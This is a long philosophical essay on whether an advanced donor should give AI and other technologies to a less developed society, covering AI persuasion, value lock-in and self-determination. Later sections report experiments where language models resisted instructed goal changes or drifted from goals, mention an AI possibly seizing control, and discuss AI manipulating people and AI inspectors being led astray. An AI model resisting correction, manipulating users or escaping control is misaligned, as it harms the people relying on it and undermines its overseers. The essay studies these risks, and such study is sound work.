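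The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length. This suggests that much of the persuasion works by changing what people believe about the facts. A voter who learns that a payment would cost less than she had thought may switch sides while still caring about the same things. A farmer who learns that a fever spreads through dirty water may stop blaming his neighbour's curse without changing his view of how neighbours should treat each other.

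Some changes of opinion after talking to a chatbot last for at least a few weeks. In a side experiment before their main one, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version made people more positive about social media, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations designed to weaken people's political views made them less confident, with effects lasting up to 21 days. Conversations designed to strengthen those views had no detectable effect.

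Moral beliefs may not behave in the same way, but if they do, the two imaginary donors would not have equal success. The chatbot from the donor that prizes obedience might be unable to make the villagers any surer of what their elders had taught them, while the other donor's chatbot could make them less sure. Those added doubts would not mean that the villagers had adopted the second donor's morals.

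These experiments show changes in style and opinion, but none shows a lasting change in values, and a few weeks would be too short to show one. The plough's effect on beliefs about women built up over many generations, so a comparable test for AI would have to follow people for years. It would also have to randomly assign villages to at least two AI systems with different moral outlooks.

### Whether the character of AI will shape culture

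In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80000_Hours, 2026), William MacAskill says he thinks AI will influence culture far more than it visibly has so far. He points to the number of people who already consult AI systems about politics, ethics and their own troubles. He expects AI to take over more and more of the economy, until choosing an AI's character is like choosing the personality of the world's workforce. He also expects people to hand over more of their own decisions to AI. Many of them won't have strong views about how it should decide, so the outcome will depend on the AI's own dispositions, which a handful of people in a few companies now choose.

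The best reply is that AI has not had this kind of influence so far, despite its success in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, yet there is still no evidence of it working outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the ability to persuade. The 1-point effect in the field experiment supports both arguments. Designers also have difficulty shaping an AI's character, which counts against MacAskill because the handful of people in charge may not get the character they choose.

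This reply is convincing about conversation, but MacAskill's argument also covers decisions that people hand over to AI, where nobody has to be persuaded. Suppose the village council lets an AI schedule the irrigation water. By custom, the oldest households draw water first. The AI gives every household an equal turn because it learned in training that fairness normally means equal shares. The council accepts the schedule because it wastes less water, and nobody argues about principles. Children who grow up with equal turns may come to see them as fair and the old custom as a privilege.

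This story moves from practice to belief in the way the plough study supports, but the schedule, unlike the plough, reflects a judgement that somebody built into the system or failed to notice in its training text. It would be designer transmission if the donor's people held that view of fairness and another donor's system would have kept the elders first. No experiment has yet followed a community through a change like this, so the argument relies on the analogy with older tools and on the fact that people already delegate such decisions.

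MacAskill would give AI systems mild, widely shared concerns for other people and have them help users think about their own values, rather than promote one moral view. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that many people find it creepy when an AI weighs their request against a plan to improve them. They might accept this from designers who shared their values, but not from those with very different commitments. MacAskill answered that an AI could often nudge people in ways they would approve of if they thought about it.

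The answer works better within one society than between two. Concerns that everyone in the donor's country shares may be controversial in the recipient's, and even inviting a user to reflect can favor one side. For example, in a family where parents decide whom their children marry, a chatbot that begins by asking the young woman what she wants is treating the decision as hers.

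## When changed values become permanent

If an AI gives every household an equal turn at the irrigation water, later villagers can still go back to letting the oldest households draw first. Premise 3 is about tools that would prevent such a return. There are few historical examples of this, so the case for the premise rests mostly on arguments about future technology, along with some mathematical models and a little data from chatbots.

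### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in more exactly, in terms of predictability. A feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. They measure uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and treats only things like the weather as chance. So if a visiting scholar works out that the farmers were always going to abandon their religion, the scholar has become less uncertain, but no lock-in has occurred.

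Suppose that ten value systems each have a 10 per cent chance of guiding the farmers' descendants in the long run. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Adding up −p log₂ p for the ten probabilities gives 3.32 bits. Then the village council puts an AI in charge of the courts, which raises one system's chance to 91 per cent and leaves the other nine with 1 per cent each. The uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits. This would count as lock-in even though the leading system still has a 9 per cent chance of losing.

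The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in differently, as a point after which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it requires saying who is unable to make the change, which is difficult if some of those involved are AI systems built not to want it. They admit that their own definition treats a ruler who rashly enforces a first guess the same as a society that has thought for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen to a good argument.

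In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" wrongly suggests that escape must be impossible. Defining lock-in as a lasting state also doesn't work well. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust without staying in any one state, and one great power's victory over another could shape the far future even if the winner's government later changed beyond recognition. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable".

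MacAskill's phrase refers to events that could easily have gone differently. Their effects must also last for much of a civilisation's existence and predictably make its future better or worse. A donor's arrival would often meet the first condition, since its ships might have landed elsewhere.

### How long a value might last

A value can be permanent in practice even if change remains possible, as a second calculation with invented numbers shows. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning a value, its half-life is about 13.5 generations, or some 340 years at 25 years per generation. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, the half-life is about 6,900 generations, or more than 170,000 years. For a value to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 0.0017 per cent per generation.

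The risk can start higher than that if it falls quickly enough. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to make themselves secure for another twenty, and then for forty. Suppose the risk of losing a value is 5 per cent in the first generation and halves with each generation after it. The value then has about a 90 per cent chance of never being lost. If the risk stayed at 5 per cent, the value would be certain to disappear eventually.

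### How advanced tools could stop change

Institutions change partly because they depend on people. Judges interpret a constitution differently from those who wrote it, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Strong AI could replace both. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes an AI that would enforce a constitution and control the police and army. Its makers would store copies in several places so that no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all. Later versions could be checked against the original, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

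Keeping an accurate record of the values is the easier part. Suppose three stored copies each have an independent one in a thousand chance of an error in the same line. If the system follows the majority, the chance of a wrong reading is about three in a million. More copies would reduce that chance further.

Applying old values to new cases is harder. The villagers' law might give land to the eldest son but not cover a family with two uploaded copies of him. A stored AI judge could rule on the case, but it would first have to learn about uploading, and what it learned might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the judge, giving them the facts in different orders and comparing their rulings. If the copies kept disagreeing, an institution that feared change enough could avoid the question or forbid the kind of philosophy that raised it. It could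 even halt technological progress, which would make stability for millions of years much easier.

A gift of strong AI would supply most of what this mechanism needs. The main exception is a reliable way to give an AI the intended goals, and even the donor may not have one.

Immortal rulers would also need no successors. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging, so a longer life would not be enough to keep them in power. An uploaded ruler could also be copied, and the copies could take over the jobs of people who might otherwise rebel.

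Choosing the values of each new generation, whether human or AI, would have a similar effect without anyone living forever. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems with designed preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose the preferences of biological children too. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who were certain to approve of the regime, but this kind of lock-in would not require a dictator. If every couple in the village chose children who would share their views on marriage, nobody would grow up to question those views. Today's embryo selection can't do this, so a donor would have to bring far more advanced biotechnology, or AI systems that came to outnumber the villagers.

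People might also make their own values permanent. The Forethought essay describes a hypothetical religious zealot who chooses to become unable to doubt, and a follower who chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey. Social pressure could spread the practice well beyond zealots. If some villagers made their loyalty to the gods unshakeable, their neighbours might become suspicious of those who refused. Such changes would be easiest for uploaded minds, because their beliefs would be stored as data, but editing those beliefs would require a much better understanding of minds than anyone has now.

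Finally, changed values could become permanent if outside shocks stopped disrupting a society. Foreigners have often upset settled arrangements, sometimes without invading. Japan had almost given up guns but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. New inventions, droughts and leaders' own mistakes have also brought down regimes, but advanced AI could help rulers foresee and prevent many of these shocks. If defence became much easier than attack, each power could keep what it held indefinitely. MacAskill adds that change would slow as a civilisation ran out of important things to invent.

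A technology transfer would only partly create the conditions for lock-in, because the donor would be a powerful outsider and its gifts would be highly disruptive at first. But a donor could hand over strong AI, leave, and prevent anyone else from interfering. The recipient's rulers could then suppress internal change without fearing a foreign power.

Vaccines, clocks and ploughs provide none of these mechanisms. The premise applies mainly to strong AI and uploading, and to biotechnology only in forms that don't yet exist.

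### Stalin with an upload

MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded himself in the 1950s, or trained an AI that closely imitated his personality. He could have filled the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could have lasted indefinitely. In reality, Stalin died in 1953, and three years later his successor, Khrushchev, denounced him.

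Suppose the uploading machine had been a gift from visitors who hated dictatorship and hoped to free Soviet citizens from illness and death. Even if nothing in its design favoured Stalin's opinions, it could have preserved his rule as it stood on the day the machine arrived. If the Soviet Union had had to invent uploading itself, Stalin would have died long before the machine was ready. By giving the machine early, the visitors would have preserved a moral outlook that the country was about to start changing on its own.

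Uplift can therefore make a society's existing morals permanent without the designers passing on any of their own. Premise 3 could be true of a gift even if premise 2 were false.

The scheme might also have failed because the copies fought each other. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a person would want things for itself. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues shot, and it is hard to imagine thousands of copies of him sharing power peacefully. An AI trained to enforce his policies, with no ambitions of its own, would probably have served him better.

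### Whose values would become permanent

A transfer could lock in the donor's values, the recipient's present values, or the values of one faction within the recipient society. The donor's values would become permanent if, for example, the AI that ran the village courts had learned about fairness from the donor's constitution and later generations could not replace that AI. The argument for holding back is mainly about this outcome, which is the only one of the three that depends on premise 2.

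A donor trying to avoid imposing its own values might train the AI on the farmers' law and customs. But if the AI then enforced that law forever, the donor would still have made the farmers' present values permanent. If the farmers kept slaves at the time, their descendants would keep slaves too.

The third outcome requires only that one group gets control of the tools before the others. On Cape York, missionaries gave steel hatchets to women and young men, and the older men lost some of their authority. A council that received the only strong AI in the region would gain far more power than those women and young men did, and could use it to impose its side of a local quarrel permanently. This may be the most likely of the three outcomes if a donor is careless, because a donor will usually give the AI to whoever is already in charge.

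A milder version of the second outcome could come from helpful personal assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has an AI assistant that learns their values. As conditions gradually change, different values come to suit them. At each step, people's values move a little towards those that fit the new conditions, and a little towards their assistant's estimate of their values, which is based on their past. The assistant updates this estimate after a delay.

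If conditions change at a steady rate, each person lags behind them by (α + λ)/(λw) steps, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates, and w is how fast the person learns from experience. At the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24. In the model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a person and an assistant can fall behind together without the person seeing any reason to stop using it.

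The model contains no data from real people, and its steps don't correspond to any number of years. It also produces delay rather than permanence, because people eventually catch up if conditions stop changing. Nor is adapting to new conditions always an improvement, since resisting social change can be a moral necessity, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the model suggests that an assistant trained faithfully on its user's own values could make those values harder to outgrow.

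### Feedback between people and chatbots

Values could also become fixed without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the next round of conversations. In the paper's mathematical model, each user estimates an unknown number from their own noisy measurements and the estimate of a single AI. The AI's estimate already includes the users' beliefs, but the users treat it as independent evidence, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

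Whether this leads to lock-in depends on three numbers multiplied together: the number of users, how much the AI trusts each user, and how much each user trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as one's own. If the product is greater than 1, the whole group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens when trust in both directions is above 0.1. With a million users, the threshold falls to 0.001, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows. The model assumes a question with a correct answer. It is less clear what double-counting evidence would mean for a question such as what children owe their parents.

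The researchers then simulated the process in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with differing opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy summarised the group's views and passed the summary back as the opinion of an expert. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. In one run, the agents began in two opposing camps. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them held a similar, extreme view, as if one camp had won, though neither had planned it. But the agents were all the same model and were told how far to trust the expert. Real villagers would also argue with each other and notice when the expert was wrong.

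Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that came up in users' messages, picked out the 2.5 per cent most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, and measured diversity by how closely related those concepts were. On their main measure, diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. The site switched to a new version of a model three times in the data, and each time the trend in diversity turned downwards. Other measures mostly gave the same results, but those for the last GPT-3.5 update were mixed.

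The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the drops weren't simply due to a change in who used the site. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was just short of significance.

These data show what people typed about, which is a poor guide to what they believed. A woman who stopped asking a chatbot about religion might be just as devout as before. A new version might also have attracted different uses when it was released, and the researchers say they are not sure why the drops occurred. Even if diversity did fall, a year of conversations can't show that the change would be hard to reverse, as lock-in requires. The study gives some reason to worry about a village with a single chatbot that keeps learning from the villagers' messages, but it is weak evidence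 that values have become fixed anywhere.

### Reasons for doubt

One objection to lock-in is that societies have always changed, and people who expected their own order to last have usually been wrong. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that societies are like roulette wheels. He relies on the mechanisms that could cause lock-in to support that claim.

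Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill's book on the long-run future offers no measure of how changeable societies are now, which makes it hard to tell whether they are becoming more rigid. He also points out that technology need not make values more alike. Writing allowed some ideas to last for thousands of years, but it also helped people produce many new ones. Schliesser thinks institutions deserve more attention than MacAskill gives them, since some keep rival outlooks alive. By the same reasoning, it would be harder to lock one set of values into a village with three competing councils and several chatbots than into a village with one of each.

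The technology might also fail. Efforts to shape an AI's character already tend to work only in narrow contexts, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every way an AI's values might drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale. Language models were told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while other messages pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 rounds. But several of the newer models strayed when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini that had already strayed. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the stock-market tests.

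That is a problem for any plan to use fresh copies of an AI as inspectors. An inspector has to read some record of what the working system has done, and reading it could lead the inspector astray. The models in this experiment date from 2025 and had only ten rounds to recover, so later systems may do better.

AI systems can also fail by keeping their old goals when instructed to change them. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced a model's instruction to maximise profit with one to minimise emissions. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 consistently kept pursuing profit. If the farmers amended their law, an AI with this fault might keep enforcing the old one. In the worst case, a badly trained AI could take control and pursue goals that neither the donor nor any of the farmers wanted. Technical failure is a reason to doubt that rulers could preserve the values they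 chose, but it doesn't guarantee that the farmers would remain free to choose.

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but people keep altering it. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because firms and nations change partly when new people join them, whereas an AI institution could reset its members to an earlier state. Hanson's stronger argument is that many immortal beings could compete with one another, and no single set of values would last unless one power defeated or contained the rest. He thinks a central authority strong enough to limit competition, even one created to give people time to reflect, might cause lock-in sooner than competition would.

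This condition is demanding for the world as a whole. Finnveden and colleagues' claim about millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Schliesser remarks that this comes close to assuming world peace. The condition is much easier to meet in a society of one million people, whose council would need to dominate only its own territory if no outsider intervened. If the donor could intervene whenever it liked, the council's values would last only as long as the donor tolerated them.

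Finnveden and colleagues allow that, even if lock-in is feasible, almost nobody may want to build an institution that they themselves could never change. But rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs, and well-intentioned people may also want permanent rules, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Small risks also add up over time. If each century brought a 1 per cent chance of lock-in, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be about 63 per cent.

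MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. This would reduce the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, by only about 18 per cent, so most of the range would remain open. The estimate is a personal judgement about humanity as a whole, and it depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years. A donor that already had strong AI could deliver it to the farmers next spring, centuries before they could develop it themselves.

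## What a society's own trajectory is and why it might matter

A gift that permanently changes the farmers' values deprives them of something only if the values they would otherwise have had were better, or were theirs in a way the new ones are not. Premise 4 relies on the second possibility. It holds that a society's own trajectory is worth preserving, but people who agree with that may mean quite different things by it.

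A society's trajectory might be its own because it would have happened without the donor, because the society would choose it knowing all the facts, because the society would approve of it after long reflection, or because it comes from the society's own arguments and institutions working at their own pace. Three imaginary societies show how far these accounts differ. In one, everybody follows a religion that foreign traders brought two hundred years ago. In another, a ruling council of twelve men wants the donor's AI to run the courts, but most women do not, because they expect it to enforce the council's marriage law strictly. The third has heard about mind uploading and asks the donor to upload everyone and remove their capacity for jealousy.

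### What would have happened without contact

The simplest test of a society's own trajectory is what would have happened if the donor had never come. With this test, the donor doesn't have to judge anyone's reasons. It also makes premise 5 almost true by definition, because withholding everything keeps history as close as possible to what it would have been without contact.

If the test excludes contact with any foreigners, the religion borrowed from the traders is not the society's own, even after eight generations. If it excludes only contact with this donor, the religion counts, but then the main difference between the traders and the donor is when they arrived. There is also no single untouched history to compare with, because a drought or a chief's early death could have sent the society in another direction. After fifty years beside the donor, nobody could work out what the villagers'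 grandchildren would have believed without it.

Under this test, the women who oppose the AI get their way only by luck, because if they had wanted it and the council had refused it, the test would still have ruled it out. The society that asks for uploading is refused outright because its request is itself a result of contact. A conservationist might treat a nature reserve this way, but unlike a forest, a society has members with opinions about its future.

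### What people would choose if they knew the facts

Under an account based on informed choice, people's opinions matter. The religion is the believers' own if they would keep it after learning where it came from and what other peoples believe, even if the traders first spread it by selling salt only to believers. The request for uploading also qualifies if the people making it understand what they are asking for.

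The farmers can't fully understand in advance how the donor's tools would change their lives. A couple who have always been capable of jealousy, for example, don't know what their marriage would be like without it. Nearly all the farmers' information would also come from the donor, which has to decide what to mention first. But an account based on informed choice also counts against holding back, because a donor that sails past without mentioning its tools denies the farmers that choice.

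It is also unclear who chooses for the society. Suppose the council votes nine to three for the court AI while seven in ten women oppose it. The council's vote settles the matter under the society's own law, but the AI might lose a poll of all adults. The donor can't say what "the society" has chosen without deciding whose opinions count, which is part of what the council and the women disagree about.

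### What people would want on reflection

People who know the facts may still choose badly because they are angry or in a hurry. Reflective endorsement is the approval they would still give after learning more and thinking longer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposes the best-known version as a goal for a future superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew more.

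Extrapolating people's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster or more cleverly, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had done more of their growing up together. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, then killing Steve is not part of his extrapolated volition. Growing up together matters because someone who did all this thinking alone would turn out differently. The result is coherent where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky considers how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, settled preference among 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused one among 60 per cent.

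An extrapolation of what a person would want can become unreliable through spread, muddle or distance. Spread is unpredictability: the person might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when they would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky thinks spread and distance should weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". If people's far wiser selves would be horrified by a plan, that is a good reason to stop. But there would be little justification for filling everyone's life with cheesecake just because those selves would probably value it hugely, for reasons nobody today can follow.

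By this standard, the borrowed religion might be only partly the believers' own. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, whose people hope to become celestial beings of pure energy, learning that such beings are a myth but still wanting to be free of hatred. The believers might likewise give up their religion's gods but keep its charity. The women's objection to the court AI would carry a lot of weight, especially if the council's support was half-hearted. The request to remove jealousy would face a high bar, because granting it would be a drastic change and people could decide either way on reflection.

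But somebody has to do the extrapolating. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could model minds in detail and would work for all of humankind. Even then, its programmers would have to choose the starting definition of volition, which might affect the result. A donor without such an AI would be guessing. Yudkowsky warns that people helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate further than the friend would readily agree to, because they guess badly and are too inclined to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks they should accept that. He mentions that society recognises an exception for parents and children, though a dangerous one. Colonial governments often described the people they ruled as children.

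### Change through a society's own reasons

On the remaining account, whether a change in values is the society's own depends on how it happens, regardless of what the values become. People there must have brought it about by arguing, experimenting, copying their neighbours or quietly ceasing to obey. It must also be slow enough for them to see the effects of one step before they take the next.

This account deals best with foreign influence. The religion belongs to the believers because they have spent two centuries arguing over it and adapting it to their needs, much as people at Edward River talked about the missionaries' God and often meant Poonchr. The Marubo leaders who limited internet hours were also directing their own society's course, although the antennas came from abroad.

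The society that wants to lose its jealousy is a harder case. If the villagers have debated the idea for two years and agreed on it, the request is their own. But if they all change on the same day, nobody will be left who can compare the two ways of living and object. On this account, then, the change should go in stages, starting with a few volunteers. The account shouldn't rule out irreversible decisions altogether, though. Researchers once tried an autopilot that worked to keep a human pilot's options open, and when it did this too strongly, it kept hovering while the pilot was trying to land. Forbidding a people every irreversible step would likewise preserve their options while preventing them from acting on some of their choices.

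This account seems the best of the four, because it explains how a people can borrow a great deal and still run its own affairs. It also gives the least support to withholding tools, because a foreign tool that the villagers examine, argue about and adapt can be part of their own trajectory.

### People who disagree with their own society

The council's decision to accept the court AI came from the society's own institutions. If the donor rejects that decision because women have no vote, it is applying its own view of who should have a say. Protecting free choice requires taking a position on whose choices matter, so the donor can't avoid bringing some of its own values.

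Withholding a tool favours some members of a society over others, just as supplying it does. If most women want a contraceptive that the council forbids, a donor that refuses to supply it out of respect for the society's own course takes the council's side. The missionaries' hatchets on Cape York had the reverse effect, weakening those in authority.

It may help to ask whether the people who object to a tool would have to live under it. The court AI would bind the women who oppose it, whereas a contraceptive would require nothing of the councillors who disapprove of it, so the women's objection carries more weight than the council's. The councillors could answer that smaller families also affect husbands and the size of every clan. They do, but nearly anything a person does affects somebody else, and accepting objections on those grounds would allow the council to forbid whatever it liked.

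Even under this rule, a donor that withholds the AI for the sake of "the women" also overrules the three in ten women in the example who don't oppose it. Some of them may hope it will judge them more fairly than their uncles do.

### Self-determination and moral insurance

Many people would rather make a decision themselves than have somebody wiser make it for them, and Mill's defence of self-government rests partly on that preference. People who make their own rules are also better able to change them. Farmers who worked out their own irrigation custom know what quarrel each rule was meant to prevent, and can adapt it when the river shifts. If a foreign AI drew up the schedule, it may be a better one, but the farmers may not know how to change it. Edward River's dependence on outside managers was a loss of this kind.

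Self-determination protects the farmers from the donor, but diversity among societies might also protect everyone, including the donor, from the donor's mistakes. Yudkowsky lists practices that later generations could regard as crimes, among them keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If later generations did condemn schooling, the farmers, who have no schools, would already have avoided that mistake.

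Suppose the donor has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about some important moral question, and the farmers have a 40 per cent chance. If the donor's view replaces the farmers', there is a 20 per cent chance that everyone is wrong. If both outlooks survive and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is only 8 per cent. Even a society that is usually mistaken can reduce the chance that everyone is wrong, provided it is sometimes right where the donor is wrong.

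The errors may not be independent. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy. People may favour their own group, for example, because doing so helped their ancestors to survive, whether or not outsiders matter less. This gives the donor a reason to doubt its own values, but natural selection shaped the farmers' values too. If there is a 10 per cent chance that evolution gave every society the same error, the risk that they are all wrong is at least 10 per cent, however many societies survive. Diversity therefore protects much better against errors that come from one society's history than against errors that all humans share.

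Keeping different moralities as insurance against moral error also helps only if someone on the mistaken side is willing to learn from the other, and the farmers bear most of the burden. Asking them to go without medicine so that humanity has another morality to fall back on would be using them. But the argument for insurance applies mainly to tools that give moral advice or make moral decisions, so it is no reason to withhold vaccines.

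### Power that outruns moral development

Sudden power might also damage people's values even if nobody wanted to influence them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argued this in 2018 by comparing people to image-recognition programs. Such a program may label ordinary photographs correctly but fail on an odd one, or on one that somebody has altered slightly to fool it. Dai suspects that human values also produce sensible judgments only in familiar situations, which are a small part of all possible situations, and nearly random judgments elsewhere.

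An AI that sincerely tried to help could push people out of that region. It could give them power faster than their moral development could keep up. It could invent pleasures that parts of the mind can't resist, as video games and social media already partly do. By looking for whatever people like best, it might in effect search for weak points in their judgement, and it might find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai thinks new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but that AI would produce new technologies faster than people learned to handle them.

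One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved by accident. It is hard to say whether the player may switch the game off, or whether saving it first makes a difference if the player never means to resume it. Gut feelings are a poor guide because they developed among people and animals that nobody could save or copy. The farmers would have the same problem when the uploading machine arrived.

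Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied that the comparison was weaker than it seemed. He agreed that quick judgements would often be horribly wrong in strange surroundings, but said that people can also reason slowly and notice when they don't understand a situation. Slow reasoning, he said, has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai answered that slow reasoning might reach the right conclusion only eventually, and perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at it. Cults and Nazism show how badly people can go wrong in the meantime. Shah agreed on balance that persuasive but mistaken arguments were a likely danger.

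Another participant thought reflection was the unsafe part. People who follow a grand theory may conclude that they should kill a whole class of people, and a gut feeling that killing is wrong may be all that stops them. Dai later suggested treating instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. That advice suits the farmers well, but following it takes time, because they can only develop a gut feeling about uploads by living among some.

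Paul Christiano, who works on making AI do what its users intend, accepted that people's judgement fails in some situations, but disagreed about how much this mattered compared with other problems and about the remedies. These remedies include learning what corrupts people's thinking, building AI that is good at helping them work out what they want, and setting sensible defaults for technologies that could manipulate them. In a later exchange, Dai put the risk from people deliberating badly at easily more than 50 per cent. They might, for example, fall for bad ideas and have AI lock them in. Christiano guessed 10 per cent for failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent for harder ones. He saw little evidence that people with secure property and a good standard of living would commonly regress permanently.

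The historical cases mostly support Christiano's view. Sex selection in South Korea, for instance, had largely ended within two decades of its peak. The heavy drinking at Edward River looks more like what Dai fears, although its causes are unclear. Neither society had to cope with anything as strange as uploading, and Korea had courts, newspapers and universities in which to argue about sex selection.

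Dai also points out that manipulating people is easier than protecting them from manipulation. A manipulator can check whether the target now holds the desired view, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. Cutting off all contact would work as a defence but would badly harm the moral development of the people it protected. So even the fear of corruption is a better reason to slow the supply of new powers than to isolate a society.

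### Lewis on power over nature

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the British writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Whoever controls a natural process can use it on their neighbours, and each generation can use it on its descendants by shaping the world they grow up in. Lewis imagined an age in which people had mastered human nature and could make their descendants whatever they pleased. Those descendants might own wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have "pre-ordained how they are to use them". A few hundred planners in that age, whom he called the conditioners, would rule over billions of people not yet born.

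Teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought that earlier teachers were also bound by the morality they taught. He believed that all cultures had recognised an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. He compared a Roman father who told his son that it was noble to die for Rome, and believed it, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father merely thought the belief useful, he was more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. The conditioners would all be like the poultry-keeper, because they would regard conscience as one more thing to manufacture.

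A donor that gave the farmers a strong AI could become their conditioner now rather than in a distant age. Lewis's distinction would then depend on whether the donor believes in what it teaches. One donor might teach obedience because it believes in obedience, and another because obedient neighbours are easier to trade with. If they send identical chatbots, the young woman gets the same advice about her marriage, so the first donor's sincerity makes little difference to her.

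The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the book sloppy in places but takes its central fear seriously, because AI could put a few people in something like the conditioners' position. His main complaint is that Lewis defines tyranny far too broadly. If shaping someone's values is tyranny unless an objective moral law authorises it, then without such a law every parent is a tyrant. Parents can't avoid shaping a small child's values by respecting the ones the child already has, because the child has hardly any. Lewis offers no advice for a world without the Tao, and the fact that such a world would be frightening doesn't show that the Tao exists.

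Carlsmith distinguishes two acts that Lewis treats as the same. Suppose Alice cares only about making paperclips. Breaking into her house and rewiring her brain so that she loves joy would wrong her. Choosing to create Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist, instead of Alice would not wrong either of them in that way. Bob is also as free as anybody else, even if his maker chose his values and predicted all his choices, because he still makes those choices for his own reasons.

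This partly answers the worry about the farmers' descendants. A powerful gift changes who marries whom and when, so within a few generations it changes which people are born. Like a child born from a selected embryo, those people can't complain that somebody changed them. But the farmers alive now are in Alice's position, and the donor would reach their grandchildren through them. Carlsmith doesn't think the distinction settles the matter either. A dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would still be a tyrant, even though he would be creating Bobs.

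For people who already exist, Carlsmith looks to ordinary standards: whether they consent, whether they understand what they are getting into, whether they can stay out of it, and how the influence reaches them. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. A chatbot that argues with the young woman would meet these standards more easily than an edit to her uploaded mind. It would meet them less easily if it were the only adviser in the region and she didn't know it had been built to favour obedience.

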